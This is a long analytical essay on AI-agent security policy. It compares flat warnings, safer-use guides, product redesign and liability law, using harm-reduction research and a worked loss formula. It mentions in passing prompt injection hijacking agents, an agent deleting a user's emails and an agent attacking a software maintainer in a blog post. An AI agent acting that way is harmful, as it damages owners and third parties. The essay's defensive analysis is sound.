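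Anthropic sells agents, and Clinton's article promotes two of them, Claude Cowork and Claude Tag. Clinton's claim that a company has less control over agents it does not know about is hard to dispute, although security software can find some of them, including OpenClaw. The argument also assumes that refusals lead to many such agents. That is an open question, and Clinton gives no figures on how many employees go ahead after a refusal. If a company of 1,000 people bans agents and 20 use them secretly, it may still be safer than if it had approved 500 users.

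Clinton writes that people go around the security team because the approved route is slow. If so, a company might reduce hidden use through the narrower remedy of answering requests faster, even if it still refused the riskiest ones.

The argument is weaker for people using agents at home. They have no security team to hide from, and approval from a public authority would not give anyone records of what their agents do or a way to switch them off.

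### Discouraging use, and what would count as failure

Advisers can practice harm reduction and still discourage risky behavior. HRI describes harm reduction as a complement to efforts to reduce drug use, and Marlatt writes that it "is not anti-abstinence", since abstinence removes most or all of the risk. In *How harm reduction can more effectively reduce employee risky behavior* (2022), Tobener likewise does not object to telling people to stop, and asks only that advisers also look after those who will carry on. A security company that recommends against OpenClaw and then explains how to run it more safely is therefore practicing harm reduction.

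Supporters differ on whether stopping should remain the ultimate aim. *Full participation in harm reduction programmes is associated with decreased risk*, a study of drug users in Amsterdam, says it should. Hawk and colleagues tell clinicians not to assume that abstinence is the patient's goal. The second view seems to suit AI agents better, because agents do useful work and a safer setup may be all an owner needs. But someone who thinks nobody should yet give an agent broad access can take the first view and still publish a guide.

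Good intentions are not enough to make a policy harm reduction. Lenton and Single (1998), in *The definition of harm reduction*, propose three criteria. The policy's main goal must be to reduce harm rather than use, it must include measures for people who continue, and it must be likely to reduce harm overall. The drug policy researchers Peter Reuter and Jonathan Caulkins, whom Marlatt quotes, express overall harm as a product:

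total harm = total use × average harm per unit of use

Advocates of harm reduction would reject any policy they expected to increase total harm. By this standard, a guide would not fail just because more people used agents. But it would fail if it halved the average harm per user and more than doubled the number of users. It could also fail without attracting any new users, if readers followed only the easy steps and then trusted their agents with far more than before.

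The total has to include harm to people other than the agent's owner, such as correspondents whose messages leak. It is also hard to measure. Health services can count new HIV infections, but someone who loses a mailbox to an agent usually has no reason to report it. Incident databases that rely on press coverage will miss most such losses.

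## The case for changing the product instead of the advice

Flat warnings and safer-use guides both leave safety to the user, who must either give up the agent or set it up correctly. Some security experts think users are the people least able to take on that responsibility. They want companies to build safer products, and to pay for the damage when they don't.

### Take9 and blaming the user

Take9, a cybersecurity awareness campaign, asked people to pause for nine seconds before clicking on a link, downloading a file or sharing something. In *Why Take9 Won't Improve Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author argue that few people would do this, because they click on links hundreds of times a day. Pausing also does little for someone who cannot tell a real message from a fake one, and Take9 did not teach people how to do so. Even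 Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing message.

Schneier and his co-author also object that such campaigns blame the user. If people can stop attacks by pausing, anyone who suffers one must have failed to pause. The two blame the systems' design instead. Nobody tells diners to check the temperature of a restaurant's cooler, because laws make restaurants safe enough for people who know nothing about kitchens.

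By this standard, much of the advice about agents is too demanding. Guides to OpenClaw are more specific than Take9, but blocking every outgoing connection that is not on an approved list is much harder than pausing for nine seconds. A guide can also become an excuse for a poor design. For example, OpenClaw's developers explain how to turn on the sandbox but leave it off by default.

The restaurant comparison has limits, though. Unlike a diner, who does not decide how the kitchen works, an agent's owner decides which accounts to connect. Only the owner knows which folder holds their tax records, so developers can make these choices easier but cannot make all of them.

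In November 2025 Bob Lord, a former security chief at Yahoo, launched a campaign called Hacklore against outdated security advice. More than 80 security professionals signed its founding statement, *An Open Letter* (2025), according to CyberScoop's *This campaign aims to tackle persistent security myths*. One of them was Eva Galperin, who wrote EFF's guide to Telegram. The signatories want to retire six common warnings, including "avoid public WiFi" and "never scan QR codes", which Tobener had also criticized. They argue that such warnings use up the limited time people have to protect themselves. They would rather people install updates, turn on a second login step, and use strong passphrases and a password manager. But they hold software makers responsible for fixing defective code, and do not expect "over a billion users to modify their behavior".

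The letter also illustrates how better products can make warnings unnecessary. Public Wi-Fi is less dangerous now because most products encrypt their traffic, and phones require permission before sharing data through a USB port. People did not have to learn anything to benefit from these changes. Nobody has solved prompt injection in agents, so the letter does not show that warnings about agents are outdated.

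### Protection that needs no effort

Specialists in injury prevention distinguish active protection, which works only if people do something, from passive protection, which works without their effort. A seat belt is active because the driver has to fasten it, and an airbag is passive. William Haddon, a pioneer of the field, developed a table for sorting the causes of injuries and ways to prevent them. The version in *A life course approach to injury prevention* lists wearing a seat belt under the person, and the presence of seat belts and airbags under the vehicle.

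Child-resistant packaging is one of the clearest successes of changing a product. In 1970 the US Congress required it for many medicines and hazardous products, and poisoning deaths fell rapidly, especially among children under five, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Describing Fatal Poisonings Among Infants and Young Children*. The economist Gregory Rodgers estimated in 1996 that the packaging had made young children's death rate from prescription drugs up to 45 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Mr. Yuk, a campaign that used stickers of a grimacing green face to warn children away from poisons, had less success.

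Even a child-resistant cap depends on an adult to close it. Caps also don't protect children from every substance, and new products such as laundry pods have brought new risks. Agents are harder to make safe than pill bottles because attackers, unlike young children, look for ways around each safeguard and share what they find.

### Building protection into agents

In *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) propose three principles for developers. An agent should have clearly defined human controllers and limited powers, and people should be able to see what it does. Several product changes would put these principles into practice.

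The simplest product change is to choose safer defaults. If early versions of OpenClaw had accepted connections only from the owner's computer by default, fewer installations would have been exposed to the internet, even among people who never read a security guide.

Online services can also limit what agents do in their users' accounts. A mail service could let an agent suggest deletions or move messages to a folder, but not delete anything. Such a limit would have saved Summer Yue's emails.

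Díaz and colleagues want an agent's permissions to change with its task, so that an agent helping with creative writing, for example, cannot delete files. Users would then not have to predict what access an agent will need. But some part of the system has to work out what the task requires, and if a language model does this, an attacker may be able to mislead that model as well as the agent.

A product can also keep passwords away from the agent, so an attacker who hijacks the agent cannot steal them. The service can instead issue a "scoped token", a key that works only for certain actions and that the user can cancel. A separate program can even hold the token and add it to the agent's requests, as in one of the sandboxes Willison was testing. However, a hijacked agent can still misuse whatever access it has, for example by sending email for the attacker if the token allows it.

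Marketplaces can check add-ons before publishing them, so users do not have to read the code. But OpenClaw's experience shows that malware scans alone are not enough.

Finally, an off switch should work whatever the model does. If Yue could have used her phone to cancel the agent's access at the mail service, she would not have needed to run to her computer. Díaz and colleagues recommend that users be able to inspect and revoke any authority they have given an agent.

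These changes would reduce the user's work but not eliminate it. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that fixed restrictions can make an agent much less useful, while relying on the model's judgment leaves the agent open to prompt injection. They therefore combine restrictions with model judgment, and still want a person to confirm critical actions such as large payments. Confirmation is active protection, because it works only if the person reads the request before approving it.

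### Making companies pay

Companies have less reason to make these changes if their customers bear the losses. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, therefore wants the law to hold companies responsible for what their AI systems do. In June 2026 a German court found Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defense that users could check the answers themselves. Air Canada had earlier lost a case over a discount its chatbot promised a customer, despite arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

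Visa and OpenAI are building agents that can shop for people, and Schneier asks whether Visa will take responsibility for purchases the customer did not want. Banks may be reluctant to do so. In October, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who gave an agent their login details would bear any losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

Schneier's legal principle is that an AI agent acts for the person or organization that deploys it. This works well for an airline's chatbot. But someone who installs OpenClaw on their own laptop arguably deploys it, so the principle could make the user responsible instead of the developer.

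European law will soon put more responsibility on makers. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt a directive that treats software as a product. A company that develops an agent, or sells one under its own brand, will have to compensate people for certain harms caused by a defect, even if the company was not careless. It cannot use its terms of service to avoid this. ActuIA explains that the directive covers injuries, psychological harm and the destruction of data that people do not use for work, but not lost money. For example, someone could claim compensation if a defective agent erased their family photos, but not if it emptied their bank account.

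The EU's AI Act does less for ordinary users of agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most of the Act's obligations apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk, and many agents may fall outside that category. The EU has also delayed the high-risk obligations until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that existing liability laws work better than new rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports doubts among legal experts. The main U.S. hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. It is also unclear whether to blame the company that built a model or the business that used it. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees gaps in liability, especially for model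 developers. Consumer protection law may reach further, as Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that it extends to the actions of autonomous agents.

The American bill most relevant to personal agents is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026 and still in committee. His office's summary of the bill, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), calls for "fiduciary-like" behavior from agents that can reach someone's email or credit cards. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put the client's interests first.

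According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill would require providers to protect users' data, follow their instructions, avoid foreseeable harm and keep records that others can audit. Users could not sign these protections away. Providers would also have to register with the Federal Trade Commission before their agents could use the interfaces of large online platforms, and the commission could remove those that broke the rules.

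The bill would also require those platforms to give agents separate access, so an agent could act for a user without controlling a browser in which the user had already logged in. But the bill does not settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake or follows an injected instruction. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a booking that is much more expensive than expected.

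Other bills focus on lawsuits. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would classify AI systems as products, and Hawley compares them to a defective toy car that injures a child (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. A separate bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy covers hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*), so it would not help someone whose agent deleted their email.

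In May 2026, China issued guidelines intended to both regulate AI agents and promote the industry, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that high-risk sectors such as healthcare will face mandatory standards and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. An agent that sorts someone's personal email would probably be in the low-risk group. In November, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and other organizations launched a voluntary pact that includes commitments on security and user protection, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026).

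China's Supreme People's Court takes a position closer to Schneier's. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that people harmed by AI software must still show that the provider was at fault. But under the official commentary, developers and providers are expected to take more care, relative to users, as a system becomes more autonomous. This seems sensible because a user who no longer chooses each step has fewer chances to prevent a mistake.

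### Agents without a vendor

OpenClaw is a difficult case for this approach because it is free and open source. Anyone can copy it and remove its safeguards, and there may be no company to sue. The new EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Several people may have contributed to a problem in even a single installation. A company supplied the model, volunteers wrote the program, a stranger wrote the add-on, and the owner connected the accounts. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem". Small developers may also lack the means to build safer software, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Vulnerable by design* acknowledges in its advice to manufacturers.

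Product changes can still protect OpenClaw's users. Mail services and banks can limit what any agent does in an account, no matter who wrote the agent. A company that sells OpenClaw under its own brand may count as a manufacturer under the EU directive. And OpenClaw's developers have fixed flaws and added malware scans without a court order.

Schneier accepts that strict liability might make many current uses of agents commercially unviable. If companies responded by withdrawing or restricting their products, some customers might turn to open-source agents with fewer protections.

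### Users who switch safeguards off

Users can also undo a safe default. American patients can ask their pharmacy for an ordinary cap instead of a child-resistant one, and many Claude Code users are willing to skip its approval prompts. A developer could remove these options, but some people have good reasons to use them. For example, a programmer might run the agent on a spare machine with nothing valuable on it.

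Making the safe option less annoying may work better than changing the advice. Owners have less reason to turn off the protection if an agent can work in a sandbox without constant approval prompts. People who never open the settings will keep a safe default.

### Until products improve

Better products will take time, and people are installing agents now. Schneier and his co-author concede that awareness training is the only option for now, because they do not expect governments to regulate the internet. In *Launching the Hacklore Project!* (The Hacklore Newsletter, 2025), Lord asks how to move the burden of safety to technology makers and admits to having "more questions than answers".

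Someone who favors changing the product therefore still has to decide whether to give users a warning or a guide in the meantime. Schneier and his co-author suggest that useful advice should make people suspicious at the right moment, then tell them what to check. Some email programs already do this by labeling messages from outside the user's organization.

An agent could do something similar when its owner tries to connect their main mailbox. It could explain that a malicious email might take control of the agent, and offer read-only access as the default. The owner could then choose the safer setting with one click, without having to find a security guide first.

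## How to compare a flat warning with safer-use advice

A flat warning may keep some people away from agents, and safer-use advice may protect some of those who use them anyway. Comparing the two means counting both effects together. Robert MacCoun, a public policy professor at Berkeley, worked out a way to do this for drugs.

MacCoun (1998), in *Toward a psychology of harm reduction*, distinguishes three ways a policy can limit the damage from a risky behavior: discourage people from doing it at all, get them to do it less, or make it less harmful when they do. MacCoun and Martin (2008), in *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime*, fit all three into the earlier formula for total harm by splitting total use into the number of users and the amount each one uses.

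Lowering one factor reduces total harm if the others stay the same, but they may change. Critics of harm reduction fear that making drugs safer attracts more users, while critics of prohibition argue that it makes drugs more dangerous for people who still take them. Either could be right in a particular case. MacCoun (1996) concedes in *Psychology of Harm Reduction* that some harm reduction measures might increase total harm.

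Use and harm can even move in opposite directions, so an official who counts only users could report success while harm grows. *Setting Goals for Drug Policy* (Caulkins and Reuter, 1997) describes a period when American surveys found far fewer cocaine users but emergency rooms recorded many more cocaine cases. Fewer than 4 percent of the people who used cocaine in a year went to an emergency room because of drugs, so this small group could grow while the much larger group of casual users shrank.

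### The formula for agents

For agents, it helps to separate users who take precautions from those who don't:

H = N × u × [s × h1 + (1 − s) × h0]

- H is the total expected loss.
- N is the number of people tempted to use an agent.
- u is the share of them who go ahead.
- s is the share of users who take precautions.
- h1 is the average loss over a year for a user who takes precautions, and h0 is the average loss for one who doesn't.

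N × u is the number of users, and the part in brackets is the average loss per user. h1 and h0 account for how much each person uses an agent, since giving an agent more tasks creates more chances of an accident.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 people are tempted to use an agent, and the only precaution is isolation. Users lose an average of $30 a year if they isolate their agent and $100 if they don't.

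After a flat warning, 600 people go ahead anyway. Only 20 percent of them isolate the agent, because the warning doesn't explain how. After a guide, 750 people go ahead, because it reassures some who would have stayed away. Of those 750, however, 60 percent isolate the agent.

| | Flat warning | Safer-use guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 600 | 750 |
| Users who isolate the agent | 120 | 450 |
| Users who don't | 480 | 300 |
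| Losses with isolation | $3,600 | $13,500 |
| Losses without isolation | $48,000 | $30,000 |
| Total loss | $51,600 | $43,500 |

Total losses are $8,100 lower with the guide than with the flat warning. The guide increases the number of users by a quarter but cuts the average loss per user from $86 to $58.

This depends on how well isolation works. To find the break-even point, keep everything else the same and set the two totals equal:

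480 × 100 + 120 × h1 = 300 × 100 + 450 × h1

18,000 = 330 × h1

h1 ≈ 54.5

The guide therefore does worse than the warning if users who isolate their agents still lose more than about $54.50 each. For the guide to do at least as well, isolation has to remove at least about 45 percent of the loss.

Changes in the other numbers could also reverse the result. The guide would do worse than the warning if 890 people went ahead instead of 750, or if fewer than about 45 percent of its users isolated their agents. The warning would also do better than the guide if it left 505 users instead of 600, a difference of 95 people.

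The same formula applies to an enforced ban. If the ban left only 200 users, none of whom isolated their agents, the total loss would be $20,000, less than half the loss under either kind of advice. These hidden users would have to lose more than $217 each for the guide to do better. This is a strong argument for bans in workplaces that can enforce them, if one ignores the benefits that employees give up.

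Advisers can also combine a warning with a guide, as in Kyle Tobener's "try not to do that, but if you do". If the combination left 650 users and half of them isolated their agents, the total would be $42,250, slightly better than the guide alone. MacCoun stresses that his three strategies are not mutually exclusive.

### Who gains and who loses

The guide lowers the total loss but shifts some of the risk to newcomers, who would have stayed away from agents after a flat warning. If the 600 people who would ignore the warning also use agents after the guide, and are as likely as the 150 newcomers to isolate the agents, they lose $16,800 less than they would after the warning, while the newcomers lose $8,700 that they would otherwise have avoided.

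MacCoun and Reuter (2001), in *Philosophical Underpinnings*, describe two ways to judge such a policy. It can be judged by whether it minimizes total harm (the "macro" view) or by whether each use is safe enough, however many people take part (the "micro" view). Governments take roughly the micro view of driving and sports. For example, they regulate how safe a car is but mostly don't try to limit the number of drivers.

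If 900 people used agents after reading the guide, the total loss would be $52,200, slightly more than after the warning. The warning would then be better on the macro view, but the guide would still be better on the micro view because the average loss per user would be $58 instead of $86. The macro view seems the better starting point for a public adviser, since the newcomers' losses are real. But losses that people accept after reading an honest account of the risks are less troubling than losses they didn't expect.

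### How advice changes behavior

The example treats the numbers as independent, but a change in one can affect the others. The Institute of Medicine's *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2001) lists three ways that making something less harmful can increase the number of users. More people may start, fewer may stop, and some who had stopped may return. Those who continue may also use it more often.

Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, point out that in theory a more harmful drug could cause less total harm because it deters so many people. But people are deterred by the danger they perceive, and a guide can change that perception without changing the danger itself. The worst guide would therefore recommend precautions that sound convincing but don't work, because it would attract users without protecting them.

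Carelessness would affect h1. Suppose the guide's readers who isolate their agents feel safe and connect more accounts, while the 120 people who isolate theirs after the warning stay as careful as before. The guide then does worse than the warning if those readers lose more than $48 each, which leaves less room for error than in the original example.

### Benefits of use

So far the formula includes only losses. MacCoun and Reuter observe that research on drug policy almost completely ignores the benefits of illegal drugs. Including those benefits can change how we judge a policy. Caulkins and Reuter point out that someone who counted them might regard the large fall in casual drug use after 1980 as a failure.

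Benefits are harder to ignore for agents, which people mostly use to get work done. Suppose an agent is worth $50 a year to its owner without isolation and $40 with it. Total benefits would be $28,800 after the warning and $33,000 after the guide. Counting them would increase the guide's advantage from $8,100 to $12,300.

But precautions can also make an agent much less useful, as Dania Durnas argued. If isolation removed the whole benefit, the warning would do slightly better, with a net loss of $27,600 against $28,500 for the safer-use advice. Few people would keep an agent isolated if that made it useless, so s would fall as well.

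A formal model of addictive products supports this concern about usefulness. Cawley and Dragone (2023) found that introducing a less harmful substitute, such as e-cigarettes for smokers, can improve or worsen health, depending partly on how enjoyable the substitute is and how well it replaces the original. Addiction probably matters much less for agents, but a sandboxed agent is similarly more likely to replace an unprotected one if it does nearly everything its owner wants.

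### Harm to others

Isolation protects other people less than it protects the owner. For example, it would not have stopped an agent from attacking the matplotlib maintainer in a blog post.

If every user's agent causes the same harm to others, with or without isolation, the guide's 150 additional users add to the total harm. Its $8,100 advantage disappears once that harm reaches $54 per user. A precaution that also protects other people, such as requiring approval before the agent publishes anything, would change this calculation.

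Harm to others matters especially for bans. MacCoun and Reuter discuss the philosopher John Stuart Mill's principle that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. Mill thought a person's own good was a reason to argue with them but not to compel them. On this view, an adviser may warn people about losing their own email, but a government needs evidence of harm to others before it bans people from using agents at home. MacCoun and Reuter add that even then, a ban is hard to justify if it does society more harm than it prevents.

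The example also assumes that every loss has a dollar value. Caulkins and Reuter ask what common unit could cover both battered children and burglaries, and it is similarly unclear how to compare lost family photos with a leaked medical record. Caulkins and colleagues recommend listing each kind of harm separately under each policy, so that policymakers can weigh the trade-offs themselves.

This would also make it harder to count only the harms that a program reduces. *Harm Reduction: A Misnomer* (2020) makes this complaint about supervised injection sites. A guide to agents might, for example, greatly reduce the number of control pages open to the internet but do nothing about prompt injection.

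### Rare disasters and reckless users

An average loss of $100 could mean that every user loses $100, or that one user in 1,000 loses $100,000 and the rest lose nothing. The formula gives the same total in both cases, but losing $100,000 could ruin someone, while most people would recover from losing $100.

Rare disasters are also hard to study. Suppose all the losses in the example come from $100,000 disasters, and isolation cuts a user's yearly risk from 10 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. If the disasters are independent, the chance that nobody in the group suffers one during the year is about 60 percent after the warning and 65 percent after the guide. A researcher who followed both groups for a year would quite likely see no losses in either and learn almost nothing about which advice was better.

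Disasters may not be independent. One malicious update or add-on can reach thousands of users at once, as the Cline attack did, so several years without a disaster would not prove that agents are safe.

Averages also hide differences between users. MacCoun and Martin explain that the heaviest drug users suffer and cause a disproportionate share of the harm. The same may be true of people who give their agents access to everything, and they may be the least likely to follow a guide.

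Suppose 48 of the 480 unprotected users in the warning group are reckless and lose $910 each, while the others lose $10. The average loss is still $100. Now suppose the guide has no effect on these 48 people, and everyone who isolates an agent is a cautious user whose loss falls from $10 to $3. The totals become $48,360 after the warning and $47,550 after the guide, so the guide's advantage shrinks from $8,100 to $810. A guide that many people follow may therefore achieve little if those people would have lost little without it.

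The Institute of Medicine suggests holding harm reduction to a higher standard of proof, because a failed measure can do lasting damage. It was considering tobacco products whose effects would take decades to measure. Advisers can correct a guide to AI agents much faster, but they can't recover data that has already leaked.

### What the evidence needs to show

Comparing the two kinds of advice requires less information than the formula suggests. N appears in both totals, so it cancels out. If one leaves aside benefits and harm to others, the size of the losses in dollars doesn't matter either, only the fraction that precautions remove. Call this fraction r, so that r = 1 − h1/h0. The guide does better when:

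users after the guide ÷ users after the warning < (1 − r × s after the warning) ÷ (1 − r × s after the guide)

In the example, r is 0.7, the left side is 1.25, and the right side is about 1.48. The guide could increase the number of users by about 48 percent before it did more harm than the warning.

This leaves four main questions for the evidence, and a fifth about other people:

1. How many people stay away because of a warning or a ban? This determines u, and "Do warnings and bans stop people?" covers the evidence.
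2. Do people who go ahead despite a ban take fewer precautions, or switch to something more dangerous? This affects s and h0, the subject of "Do those who ignore a ban end up less safe?"
3. Does a guide attract new users or make existing ones careless? "Does safer-use advice increase use or carelessness?" looks at these effects on u and h1.
4. How much of the loss do precautions prevent? "Which precautions work for agents?" examines r.
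5. How much harm falls on people other than the owner, and do precautions reduce it? "Harm to other people and models that keep changing" takes up this question.

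## Do warnings and bans stop people?

The worked example assumed that 600 of 1,000 tempted people would use an agent despite a flat warning. That number was invented, but researchers have measured how many people obey warnings and bans in other fields. The most informative studies compare what people did after receiving a warning with what similar people did without one. No study of this kind seems to exist for AI agents, so the evidence comes from drugs, sex, smoking, alcohol, web browsers and one government's block on ChatGPT.

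### Lessons and advertisements for teenagers

Since 1983, Drug Abuse Resistance Education (D.A.R.E.) has worked with police to teach American schoolchildren not to use drugs. *A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review* (Pan and Bai, 2009) combined 20 evaluations of the program. The overall effect on drug use was smaller than what statisticians conventionally call "small". The effect did not vary across the studies, so there was probably no group of schools where the program worked well.

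*D.A.R.E./keepin' it REAL elementary curriculum* describes the effects of the first version of D.A.R.E. as neutral or small and positive. D.A.R.E.'s scientific advisers recommended a different curriculum in 2012, so the older results may not apply to what it teaches now. Schools kept using the program despite its weak results, and it still reaches more than 1.2 million American students.

The US government also tried advertising, through the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign. For an evaluation published in 2008, Robert Hornik and colleagues interviewed a national sample of young people up to four times between 1999 and 2004. Nearly all of them had seen the ads, so the researchers compared those who recalled seeing more ads with those who recalled fewer.

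Drug Policy Facts' *No Significant Effects from Exposure to Federal Antidrug Media Campaign* quotes the findings of a report by Congress's audit office. Young people who saw more ads were no less likely to try marijuana, and existing users who saw more were no more likely to quit. In one round of interviews, those who had seen more ads were more likely to start, and the same was true of some groups, including girls, over the whole campaign. With several rounds and many subgroups, a few such results could be due to chance, so it seems safer to conclude that the campaign failed than that it backfired.

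Sex education provides stronger evidence, because researchers can assign students to different lessons at random. *Impacts of Four Title V, Section 510 Abstinence Education Programs* (Devaney, Fortson and colleagues, 2007) evaluated four programs that received federal money to teach abstinence outside marriage. It followed up 2,057 students in Virginia, Florida, Wisconsin and Mississippi four to six years after they enrolled. Students in the programs were no more likely to have abstained than students in the control group. Among students who had had sex, the two groups had started at the same average age and had similar numbers of partners. Program students were also no more likely to have had unprotected sex, which some critics had feared.

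*Efficacy of a Theory Based Abstinence-Only Intervention Over 24 Months* (Jemmott, Jemmott and Fong, 2010) reports a better result from a later trial, which randomly assigned Black middle school students in low-income city schools to different courses. Over the next two years, 33.5 percent of those who took an eight-hour abstinence course had sex, compared with 48.5 percent of a control group who learned about other health topics. That is a reduction of almost a third, although it relies on the students' own reports.

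The course was not typical of abstinence education. According to the Guttmacher Institute's *Review of New Study on a Theory-Based Abstinence Program*, it was not a rigid "until marriage" program of the kind that had received significant federal funding. The students were also only about 12, so most had not yet had sex. Most people who read a warning about AI agents are adults, and many have already tried an agent.

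The trial also shows why counting users is not enough. The abstinence course had no significant effect on unprotected sex, which is the riskiest kind. Another group took a course that covered both abstinence and condoms. After two years, 64 of 95 students in the abstinence group and 57 of 97 in the combined group reported abstaining, according to *Abstinence-Only Education and Teen Pregnancy Rates*. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

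Campaigns against smoking have done better than the campaign against drugs. *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths* estimates that a national campaign by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept about 348,000 Americans aged 11 to 18 from starting to smoke between 2014 and 2016. The study was not a randomized trial either, and young people who remember antismoking ads may differ from those who don't. But the FDA had tested its messages on young people before broadcasting them, and about nine in ten reported seeing the ads within seven months.

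Florida's "truth" campaign against smoking, which *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* describes as particularly effective, belonged to a program with a $78 million budget. Few warnings about software get comparable money or preparation. A security company's blog post about OpenClaw reaches far fewer people, who may read it only once.

### Does fear work?

Many warnings about agents try to frighten readers with stories of deleted emails and stolen passwords. Some health educators think frightening messages make people defensive and do more harm than good. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) tested this by combining 248 samples totaling 27,372 people. It compared the attitudes, intentions and behavior of people who received a more frightening message with those of people who received a milder one or none.

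The frightening messages worked, with an average effect of d = 0.29, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by how widely individuals vary. At that size, the average person who saw the frightening message moved further toward its advice than about 61 percent of the comparison group. The effect was modest, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which the messages backfired.

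In 21 samples from studies with at least three levels of fear, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. Messages worked better when they also told people that they could take the recommended step, or that the step would protect them. In one study, increasing the threat had no effect on people's intentions when the message gave little such assurance (d = −0.01), but a large effect when it gave more (d = 0.81). Results varied a lot between studies, though, and in another study the message without any assurance had the largest effect.

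Fear was also more effective when a message recommended a single action, such as getting a vaccine, than when it recommended something people must keep doing, such as exercising. This matters for phrasing warnings about agents, because "Never use an agent" requires continuing restraint while colleagues and friends recommend new products, whereas "Disconnect your agent from your main mailbox today" requires one action. But a warning that explains how to disconnect an agent is no longer entirely flat, because it gives instructions to people who already use one.

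These results may overstate how much people will change what they do, because intentions are easier to change than behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. The only study that measured behavior found that people who saw a flipchart with a frightening message were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccine than people who saw one without it. Research on computer security has a similar weakness. In *When information security depends on font size*, a more prominent and threatening warning made people more afraid and more inclined to protect themselves, but this doesn't show that they changed their settings.

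### Warnings at the moment of decision

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, tested whether people ignore browser warnings, using data on more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome displayed to users who had agreed to share usage data. Security specialists had long assumed that people ignore them, partly because participants in laboratory studies often did.

The study covered warnings about malware (harmful software), phishing (fake sites that steal passwords) and insecure connections, where the browser cannot confirm that it has reached the right site. Users could dismiss any of these warnings and continue. The table gives the share of warnings that they dismissed.

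| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Insecure connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users therefore obeyed five of the six warnings, all except Chrome's warning about insecure connections. One of the reasons Akhawe and Felt suggest for the gap between the browsers is that Firefox could save a user's decision to accept a particular site, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit.

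People seem to pay less attention to warnings they see often, an effect known as habituation or warning fatigue. Chrome users dismissed the most common type of connection warning 82 percent of the time and a rarer type 57 percent of the time. They also dismissed the common type faster, and about half of those who dismissed it did so within 1.7 seconds. Approval prompts in agents may have the same problem, which the section "Which precautions work for agents?" discusses.

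The results also suggest that technical skill does not make people more likely to heed warnings. Firefox users on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, dismissed 35 percent of phishing warnings, compared with 9 percent on Windows. Linux gives no extra protection against phishing, but its users may have been more confident, more curious or more irritated by the warning. Many of OpenClaw's first users were hobbyists and programmers, whom a browser-style warning might be least likely to stop.

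Google later redesigned Chrome's warning about insecure connections. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) describe how they simplified its wording, made the safe choice a bright blue button, and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". They then showed several versions to different users at random. With the original warning, 31 percent of users turned back. The new wording raised this to only 32 percent in the old design, but to 58 percent in the new one.

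After Google released the new warning to everyone, the share of people who turned back rose from 37 to 62 percent. It was still 61 percent several months later, so the improvement was not just due to novelty. But the warning did not teach people much. In a survey with two answer choices, 49 percent of people who read the new text correctly identified the danger, about the same as guessing. Felt and colleagues acknowledge that some users may have missed the hidden link or switched to another browser, although they saw no complaints about this.

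The same advice was much more effective when the redesign made the safe choice easier, which supports the argument for changing products. An agent that offers read-only access by default could also require an extra step for full access.

A browser warning, however, has advantages over a newspaper article about agents. It appears just as the user is about to take the risk, it concerns one particular site, and the user can usually turn back easily. Someone who has spent an evening installing an agent wants to use it, and would have to give that up to heed a warning.

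### Alcohol, ChatGPT and rules at work

Bans can reduce use more than advice does, but people find ways around them. The United States prohibited making, selling and transporting alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Official sales figures are useless for this period, so in a 1991 paper the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated consumption from records such as alcohol-related deaths and arrests. They concluded that consumption fell at first to about 30 percent of its level before Prohibition, then rose over the next several years to about 60 or 70 percent of that level.

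Prohibition therefore stopped a good deal of drinking at first, but much less once illegal suppliers had established themselves, so judging the ban by its first year would greatly overestimate its lasting effect. Miron and Zwiebel also found that consumption was about the same just after repeal as in the last years of the ban, so it is hard to say how much the law itself was still reducing drinking by then.

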